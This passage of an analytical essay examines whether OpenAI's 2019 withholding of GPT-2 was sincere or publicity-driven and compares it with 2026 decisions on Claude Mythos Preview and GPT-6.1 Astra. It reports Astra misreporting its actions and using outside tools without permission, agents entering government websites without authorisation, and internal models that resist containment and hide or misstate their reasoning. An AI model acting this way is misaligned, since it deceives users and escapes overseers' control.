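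OpenAI said it needed the structure because it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. According to Fortune (2019), OpenAI's corporate competitors often belonged to cloud-computing companies and did not pay market rates for server time. Donations had also fallen far short. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) said that Musk pledged $1 billion but never came close to paying it. One of Musk's lawyers put his donations at $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

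In return for its $1 billion, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for commercialising the technology. Microsoft (2019) said in its press release that the partnership rested on "shared values of trustworthiness and empowerment". A reputation for caution may have helped OpenAI in the negotiation, but the press release is weak evidence of this because companies usually praise each other when they announce a deal.

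### Why the sequence does not show a motive

OpenAI's business plans were older than the GPT-2 announcement, so the sequence in the table, from the public alarm in February to the new business in March and the billion dollars in July, does not by itself show a plot. On 7 March 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew that it wanted to build "a closed, for profit thing". Jack Clark told TechCrunch in March 2019 that OpenAI had been discussing the change with everyone involved for more than a year. Scott testified in May 2026 that he had learned of the $500 million round and the new structure over dinner with Sam Altman in 2018, according to GeekWire.

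Withholding GPT-2 therefore did not cause the restructuring. The same dates also support the critics a little, because OpenAI was already looking for money in February 2019 and so had more reason than an ordinary charity to welcome publicity. But this does not show that publicity drove the decision. OpenAI would have needed investors whether or not its staff were worried about fake news, so its need for money has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two explanations.

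The withholding paid off only if Microsoft would have invested less, or not at all, had OpenAI published everything in February. Microsoft's records suggest otherwise. The fullest explanation of Microsoft's interest is in *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange of 12 June 2019. Scott told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Bill Gates that he had dismissed the leading laboratories while they competed at games. He changed his mind when they built language models that Microsoft "couldn't easily replicate", and became "very, very worried" about Google's lead.

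Scott's example was BERT, which Google had published in full. Microsoft still needed about six months to train its own version because its infrastructure was not up to the task. He was therefore impressed by the ability to build such models, which a laboratory keeps after publishing one. By the same reasoning, releasing GPT-2 would have done little to lower Microsoft's opinion of OpenAI. The public text of the email does not mention GPT-2 or its withholding, but Microsoft redacted long passages, which makes that absence weaker evidence.

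Other records fit the email. Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board for the money that month, and Scott warned in an appendix that without OpenAI the company faced "gaps in experience and talent". He also wanted a customer whose heavy use of Microsoft's cloud would show what the company still needed to build. Nadella testified that he and Scott had found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than the alternatives. GPT-2's quality, rather than the decision to withhold it, therefore probably helped bring in the billion dollars.

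A well-publicised laboratory could not simply expect such an investment. Gates wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI and told Nadella that he was going to "burn this billion dollars", as Nadella recalled in an interview covered in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

Most of these documents became public because Musk's lawyers selected them to show that OpenAI had traded its mission for money. They lost the case, as KTVU reports in *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. An internal message describing GPT-2's withholding as a way to attract investors would have helped their case, but GeekWire went through more than 200 of the documents and reports no such message. This is modest evidence in OpenAI's favour. However, the case was about the company's structure, so the lawyers may not have looked very hard for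 messages about a model from 2019.

### Caution that paid

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, through an API, which lets customers send text to a model running on OpenAI's computers and get its answer back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. First, selling access would help pay for its research. Second, the model was too expensive for most people to run. Third, an API would let OpenAI limit misuse by approving customers, reviewing their applications and cutting off anyone who produced spam or faked grassroots support.

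The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) noted the irony that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology. The two positions are consistent, because OpenAI could supervise the API's customers. But in 2020 selling supervised access made sense for both safety and revenue, so nobody could tell from the decision which motive was behind it. OpenAI deserves some credit for listing revenue first among its reasons.

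The experience with GPT-2 thus gave OpenAI a ready argument for a profitable policy of keeping its models for paying customers. Two facts count against the idea that OpenAI planned this in February 2019. It said a month later that it was not making products, and it released the full GPT-2 for free in November, after the Microsoft deal. The release is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-2 had lost most of its commercial value by then. The Brown students' copy had been public since August, and OpenAI and Microsoft were building the supercomputer on which OpenAI would train GPT-3. Still, a company that had planned all along to reserve its models for paying customers would have had no need to publish GPT-2.

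### The ledger

| Item | What the record documents | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs** | | |
| Goodwill among researchers | Public anger and mockery | How many shared it, and for how long |
| Reputation for openness | Repeated accusations of betrayal | How much was due to GPT-2 and not the for-profit arm |
| Citations | None lost | That a full release would have brought more |
| Staff time | Partnerships, monitoring, a detector and a report | The price, and how much of the work OpenAI would have done anyway |
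| Product revenue | None, since OpenAI had no product | That it could have licensed GPT-2 |
| **Gains** | | |
| Press attention | Worldwide headlines about the danger | How much coverage a full release would have got |
| Standing with policymakers | Approval from many people in AI policy | Any influence that followed |
| Recruitment | Job advertisements in the announcements | Whether anyone joined, or stayed away, because of the decision |
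| An exclusive model | About six months without a comparable public copy | That exclusivity was worth money |
| Investment | $1 billion from Microsoft while OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 | That withholding it made any difference |

Press attention is the gain that most clearly came from the withholding itself. GPT-2's unicorn story would have impressed reporters anyway, but a full release would have been news for only a few days. In October, Crootof looked back on "nearly a year of suspense and controversy", and there would have been no suspense if anyone could have downloaded the full model from the start.

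Withholding GPT-2 may have attracted researchers who wanted a laboratory that took risks seriously and deterred others who wanted to be free to publish. OpenAI was clearly trying to hire, since it ended the announcement of its new company with another invitation to apply, but nothing in the record connects any hire with GPT-2.

### Was it a costly signal?

What OpenAI lost and what it gained have no common unit, so one can't be subtracted from the other. But no revenue was at stake, so it is hard to argue that OpenAI clearly lost more than it gained. It was probably close to the first row of the illustrative table, where a developer with no concern about harm would also have withheld the model. The popular claim that OpenAI acted against its own interest is therefore weak, at least if "interest" means what the organisation as a whole stood to gain.

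This judgement is based on what happened, but the model depends on what OpenAI expected. If its staff expected a cost of 5 and the actual cost was 2, their decision still revealed concern. There is some evidence that they expected a high cost, because a senior employee recalled in 2020 that the team had expected a miserable reception. But OpenAI also expected journalists to be interested, and briefed them, so its staff may have expected a high benefit too.

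The benefit and the harm also fell on different people. Fame helps an organisation that is seeking funds, but a researcher whose colleagues are laughing at him on Twitter may not feel the benefit. For some of the scientists named on the GPT-2 paper, supporting the decision could have been a real sacrifice, even if OpenAI gained more than it lost. Allowing for all this, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 in favour of concern seems fair. It would move a reader from even odds to 57%, a much smaller shift than Hao's testimony produces.

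Making little sacrifice doesn't count against a developer's sincerity either. The concerned developer in the first row would also have withheld its model at a cost of 5, but it never faced that cost. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) observes that everyone would like the benefits of making a commitment without the burden of following through, and recommends looking beyond stated commitments to the signals that organisations give off in ordinary business. The alarmed messages that OpenAI staff reportedly exchanged before the GPT-2 announcement are such a signal, and are more informative than the withholding itself.

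If OpenAI lost little by withholding GPT-2, the decision is easier to justify, because a smaller danger would be enough to warrant the delay. But a small sacrifice also proves little about OpenAI's character. A larger loss would be better evidence of character but would make the decision harder to justify, so its defenders have to be careful which argument they make.

OpenAI lost little by withholding the full model, but that doesn't show how much others lost, which also matters here. Academics went without the full model for up to nine months, and people building detectors had less to work with.

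### A judge with a stake in the verdict

OpenAI alone decided whether GPT-2 was too risky to publish, and it also stood to gain or lose by the answer. A developer in that position feels its own benefits and costs in full, but other people's only as far as it cares about them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that withholding a model prevents harm worth 1 to the public and costs outside researchers 4, while the developer gains 3 and loses 2. Everyone taken together is worse off by 2:

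$$1-4+(3-2)=-2$$

The developer still comes out ahead by 1, so it withholds the model. It could do this without lying about the danger, if it is a little too ready to believe an argument that suits it.

The bias can also favour release. Suppose withholding a model would lose a company 5 in sales and gain it nothing from publicity, and the company values avoiding the harm at 4. It will release the model even if the public would suffer harm worth 10. The direction of the bias depends on how the developer makes money. In early 2019 OpenAI had no sales to lose, so any bias probably favoured withholding. Once it had customers, it had a reason to open access to its models while keeping the weights to itself.

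Withholding a model also deprives outsiders of the evidence they would need to check the judgement. Hardly anyone outside a company can show that it was mistaken to withhold a harmless product, whereas the victims of a harmful release can at least point to the harm. In February 2019, EFF was "not convinced" that a single research organisation could objectively evaluate the ethical and policy effects of its own work, and urged OpenAI to consult a wider group before making such decisions again.

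OpenAI understood this kind of conflict where money was concerned. The new company's rules allowed only a minority of the board to hold a financial stake at any one time, and only members without one could vote when the interests of investors might conflict with the mission. That rule is sensible, but it works only if someone notices the conflict. A conflict is obvious in a decision about payouts to investors, but easier to miss in a decision to withhold a language model, which looks like a question of safety even if it also brings publicity to a company that is raising money.

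OpenAI's February and May statements on GPT-2 do not mention a board vote. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, signed the announcements of both GPT-2 and the new company. Tasha McCauley, whom OpenAI listed in March as a non-employee board member, had read a draft of the February post, which was the nearest thing to an internal check. The conflict of interest grew after March, because OpenAI had moved most of its staff into the new company, which it had designed partly to offer them "startup-like equity". Some of the people who decided on the later releases may therefore have had a financial stake that they did not have in February.

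OpenAI's stake in the decision doesn't mean it judged wrongly. But it could easily have made its judgement easier to trust by disclosing more. In the February post, it said that it was hiring but not that it was raising money for a new for-profit company, which it announced 25 days later.

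## Whether later decisions followed the 2019 example

In 2019, OpenAI judged its own model while it had a stake in the outcome. Over the next few years, several people proposed ways to guide such judgements or have a neutral party make them. But when Anthropic and OpenAI held back models in 2026, each company still made the decision itself.

### Proposals without force

In 2021, the Partnership on AI published its six recommendations for individual researchers, leaders of research groups, and conferences and journals. Broadly, it asked them to consider early on how their work could do harm, and to discuss those harms openly when publishing it. The Partnership could not make anyone comply. Its advice was also about research papers, and OpenAI was by then selling access to GPT-3, so some of the most important decisions were no longer about academic publishing.

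Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's 2019 report, published *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* in 2023, after moving to Hugging Face. She described six ways to release a model, from most closed to most open: keeping it entirely private, staged release, a hosted demonstration, access through an API, downloadable weights, and publishing everything. She argued that closed models concentrate power in a few companies and are hard for outsiders to study, while open ones are hard to control. Her scheme is more precise than "released" and "withheld", but it does not require developers to choose any particular option.

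A 2021 proposal from Stanford called for a neutral board to handle staged releases. Such a board could have removed the conflict of interest OpenAI had in 2019, because its members would have gained nothing from publicity or investment. They would still have needed a way to measure how dangerous a text generator was, which nobody had, and a way to make developers follow their decisions.

None of these three efforts bound anyone. News reports about the 2026 decisions do not mention a neutral board taking part in them.

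### OpenAI after GPT-2

OpenAI did not repeat its staged release of increasingly large models. It offered GPT-3 only through paid access and did not publish the weights of a new language model for more than five years. According to The Decoder, the industry settled on securing models before releasing them. Developers attacked their own models before launch to find weaknesses, trained them to refuse harmful requests, and published their test results. Some, such as Meta, also published weights.

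When OpenAI was about to publish weights again in 2025, Sam Altman postponed the launch indefinitely to allow more safety tests. He wrote in a post that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" and that this was new for OpenAI (quoted in The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). It was not entirely new, since OpenAI had faced the same problem with GPT-2. A few weeks later, in August, OpenAI released both sizes of the model, gpt-oss, on the same day.

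### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not offer the model to the public. In the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports test results, Anthropic attributed the decision to a "large increase in capabilities" (quoted in Trent, *Anthropic's Mythos*). Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to find flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack.

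The Decoder describes several of the flaws that Anthropic said the model had found without human help. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone undetected for 16 years, although an automated testing tool had run the faulty line of code five million times. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote a working exploit for it.

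Anthropic also compared the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. On a set of flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In a test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took full control of one.

OpenAI had no comparable evidence in February 2019. It could show that GPT-2 wrote fluent text, but it could only guess that such text might damage an election. OpenBSD's programmers, by contrast, can check a reported flaw in their own system. Anthropic did choose which examples to publicize, as OpenAI had when it published GPT-2's story about unicorns, and outsiders could not check its total of "thousands" of serious flaws while most of them were still secret. But even a few confirmed flaws in such heavily tested software are hard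 to explain if the model was ordinary.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic called this Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million in free usage. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

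OpenAI had used the term "responsible disclosure" for GPT-2, but it fits Mythos much better. Anthropic's partners could use the delay to fix specific flaws, and each fix would protect people even after attackers got a similar model.

The Decoder also cites outside programmers as independent support. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux operating system, said that AI-written security reports had gone from obvious rubbish to serious work within about a month. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. They had no reason to promote Anthropic, but they were describing AI tools in general, not Mythos. Their experience makes the danger more credible, but it also suggests that attackers could already get capable models elsewhere, which would make withholding Mythos less useful. Simon Willison noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had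 a strong reputation for finding security flaws. Scientific American found that security experts agreed Mythos's abilities mattered, though some doubted the most alarming claims.

### The return of the publicity charge

In *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the AI education company DeepLearning.AI was quick to compare Anthropic's caution with OpenAI's over GPT-2. It recalled that the world had enthusiastically welcomed GPT-2's successors and adjusted to their faults. It said Anthropic's caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt".

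The charge grew louder on 9 June. Nolan reported that Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone that day and a companion model, Claude Mythos 5, to the partners who already had the Preview. Anthropic had kept models of this class from the public for 63 days, while OpenAI had withheld the full GPT-2 for 264. Marcus called the pattern "scare, hype, release". He pointed to the Anthropic founders named on the GPT-2 announcement and to the jump in the company's valuation after the April warning, and noted that the world had not ended.

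Marcus is right that Anthropic gained attention, and probably right that the attention did it no harm with investors. But the release does not show that the April warning was false. Anthropic said in April that it would first develop safeguards on a less risky Claude Opus model, then make models like Mythos widely available. It released Fable 5 with safeguards and ran it on computers it controlled, so it could still block requests or withdraw the model. Marcus dismissed the safeguards as "tacked" on. The right question is whether they were good enough, but he did not offer a test of them. Two quiet months are not enough to settle whether the precaution was needed, and nine were not enough in 2019.

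The same day, an old article about GPT-2 resurfaced on Hacker News. One commenter argued that caution had been fairer in 2019, when fluent machine-written text was a complete unknown, but that by 2026 people understood what better language models did to society, so calling Mythos dangerous was more of a marketing gimmick. The commenter has a point about uncertainty, since waiting is most useful when there is a lot to learn. But people learn little from using chatbots about the effects of a program that breaks into operating systems.

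Another user asked what a laboratory could publish to convince people that a warning was genuine, and a third began to answer that it was almost impossible. But a laboratory can demonstrate danger by disclosing flaws that others can verify. Its motive is harder to show, because real flaws also make good publicity, and outsiders cannot tell from them how much Anthropic wanted the headlines.

### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

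On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved while carrying out ordinary work, whereas its concern with GPT-2 had been what people would do with the model. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that Astra did worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully which actions it had taken and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. Without asking, it sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

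Despite these faults, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, and OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing the problem as a trade-off. Developers want a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle but stays within the task the user set.

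Reporters differed over whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or delayed it. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model, while an Associated Press story published by NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), called it a delay. OpenAI skipped to the next version, launching GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on one form of deception, so OpenAI at least examined the new model for the kind of fault that had stopped the old one's release.

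The cancellation was probably a small sacrifice. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so customers could already buy a very capable model. Prices in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) imply that GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI gave up whatever extra business an upgrade would have brought between October and mid-November, but it also sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model from the same generation.

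Pearl called GPT-6.1 Astra a faulty product and credited OpenAI for not shipping it. The description is fair, which limits what the case can show about self-governance. A model that misleads its users and acts without permission mainly hurts paying customers, who can complain or go elsewhere, so a company that cared only about profit might well have cancelled it too. Most potential victims of GPT-2 and Mythos were strangers, such as voters reading fake news or hospitals with vulnerable computers. A developer has much less commercial reason to protect them, so the decisions about those two models are better tests of whether it will restrain itself for other people's sake.

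The announcement may also have had a political motive. According to NPR, OpenAI made it a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when companies faced new pressure over how people could abuse their models. OpenAI may have wanted to look responsible, but it also had recent reasons to worry. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had entered government websites without authorisation.

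### The three decisions side by side

| | GPT-2 (2019) | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm demonstrated beforehand | None, only fluent samples | Real software flaws and working exploits, though no attack on a victim | Deception and unauthorised actions in OpenAI's own tests |
| Outside testing | A few journalists at first, research partners from May | More than 50 organisations, all with Anthropic's permission | None reported |
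| Revenue forgone | None, since OpenAI had no product | About two months of public sales | Extra sales from an upgrade for some weeks |
| Ease of replication | Students published a copy after six months | Rivals were already close | Hardly matters, since the problem was a fault and not a rare ability |
| Stated condition for release | None in February, a loose one in August | Safeguards tried first on a less risky model | None, since OpenAI moved on to later models |

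Of the three cases, Mythos is the strongest example of a developer showing restraint. Anthropic had evidence that others could check, gave up sales to the public, and said in advance what had to happen before a wider release. But it listed steps to complete without saying how many attacks the safeguards had to block, so it could decide for itself when they were ready.

The entry on replication needs some support, because no outsider has rebuilt Mythos. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws and develop new exploits against many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic had described Mythos in much the same terms to justify withholding it in April. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale, with safeguards, in September, five months later. The Brown students took slightly longer to publish their copy of GPT-2.

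### How long voluntary limits last

Anthropic went further than OpenAI had with GPT-2 by promising restraint before it had a particular model to restrain. In a policy first published in September 2023, it committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and critics held this against it that November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

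There is a reasonable argument for dropping the promise to pause. A company that stops while its competitors carry on loses income and influence, and the world may be no safer. But this was just as true in 2023. A promise to pause is meant for times when competition makes pausing painful, so outsiders should not rely on one that a company can withdraw as such a time approaches.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview only two months after dropping the commitment, so it remained cautious without the rule. But if it had released Mythos immediately, critics could mostly have said that it showed poor judgement, whereas under the old policy they could have asked whether it had broken a written promise.

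OpenAI's written safety policy affected its conduct in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities, a category defined in that policy. OpenAI expanded its testing and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August it announced a pause in some model work, while Anthropic insisted that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and released the model on 3 September.

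OpenAI had no such category in 2019, so this is progress. The model reached the critical level, but OpenAI released it with stronger protections, so the category triggered precautions rather than a ban. That may be the more sensible design, but it still leaves OpenAI to judge whether the precautions are enough. OpenAI made that judgement less than four weeks after raising the alarm, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

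OpenAI might have needed only ten days to improve its security, so the pause was not necessarily a token one just because it was short. But outsiders usually can't tell whether a company is resuming because it finished its safety work or because it ran out of patience, since it announces that it is resuming in either case.

### When the withheld model goes on working

In 2019, a withheld model did very little. GPT-2 could not act on its own, and OpenAI had little use for it. Developers now use unreleased models heavily. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Mills attributes some of the industry's worst security incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, to unreleased models.

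Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Tests had shown the models to be hard or impossible to contain. Some of the most advanced also hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it, which makes them harder to supervise. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

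This is better evidence of real fear than outsiders had in 2019, when they had little more than one anonymous employee's memory of alarmed messages. Two dozen sources are hard to explain as a publicity plan, particularly as several of them criticised their own bosses. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety. Their accounts are therefore good evidence of fear among the staff, but much weaker evidence of fear among the people who make the final decisions.

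Some people inside and outside the companies suggested keeping future frontier models for internal use. That would have removed nearly all of the risk from GPT-2, but it would not do so for these models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company that keeps its best model to itself can also use it for research that its competitors cannot match, so it may give up less by withholding the model than it appears to. By the costly-signal test, withholding would then reveal less about the company's motives. Crootof's pretext problem is therefore much more serious for a model that can do a researcher's work.

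### False alarm or useful practice

Critics of the 2019 decision can argue that it made later warnings less credible. People remember that GPT-2 was called too dangerous to release and that nothing bad happened, but few remember how OpenAI qualified its warning.

The size of this effect depends on how much a reader learns from one false alarm. Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or alarmist. Both kinds warn about 90% of dangerous models, but a careful one also warns about 10% of harmless ones and an alarmist one about 60%. Suppose too that one new model in ten is dangerous. If $f$ is the chance of a warning about a harmless model, then

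$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{warning})=\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{0.1\times 0.9+0.9f}$$

At first $f$ is 35%, the average of 10% and 60%, so a warning means a 22% chance of danger. After one false alarm, the reader should think the developer is six times as likely to be alarmist as careful. That raises $f$ to about 53%, so the next warning means only a 16% chance of danger.

The loss is modest, and evidence can make up for it. If the developer also demonstrates something nine times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one, the reader's probability that the model is dangerous should rise from 16% to 63%. On these invented figures, a developer with a poor record can still be believed if it provides such evidence, but its last mistake greatly weakens its credibility if it offers only a blog post expressing concern.

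The reaction to Mythos fits this fairly well. Marcus and DeepLearning.AI both used GPT-2 to cast doubt on the new warning. But Marcus mainly complained that so many people had believed it, including the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, and some of the world's largest technology companies joined Glasswing. This suggests that GPT-2 had not led the public to dismiss such warnings.

Defenders reply that GPT-2 was a low-stakes rehearsal. Miles Brundage made a version of this argument in 2025, when he said the staged release had foreshadowed OpenAI's later practice. Some of the same people were involved later, which gives the argument some support. Clark, for example, took charge of Anthropic's new institute on AI's effects on society in March 2026. But Marcus cites the same overlap as proof of a repeated trick, so it doesn't show which view is right.

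If withholding GPT-2 served as a rehearsal, later decisions should have been handled better. In April 2026 Anthropic did handle the evidence, outside access and the plan for wider release better than OpenAI had in February 2019. It may have learned this from GPT-2, but it is at least as likely to have learned it from computer security, where researchers had for decades followed established practices in all three areas when handling dangerous discoveries.

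Neither 2026 decision used staged release, the method OpenAI had hoped to teach. It was designed for weights that anyone could download. Anthropic and OpenAI now sell access to models that run on their own computers, where they can choose customers, watch for abuse and change the safeguards after launch.
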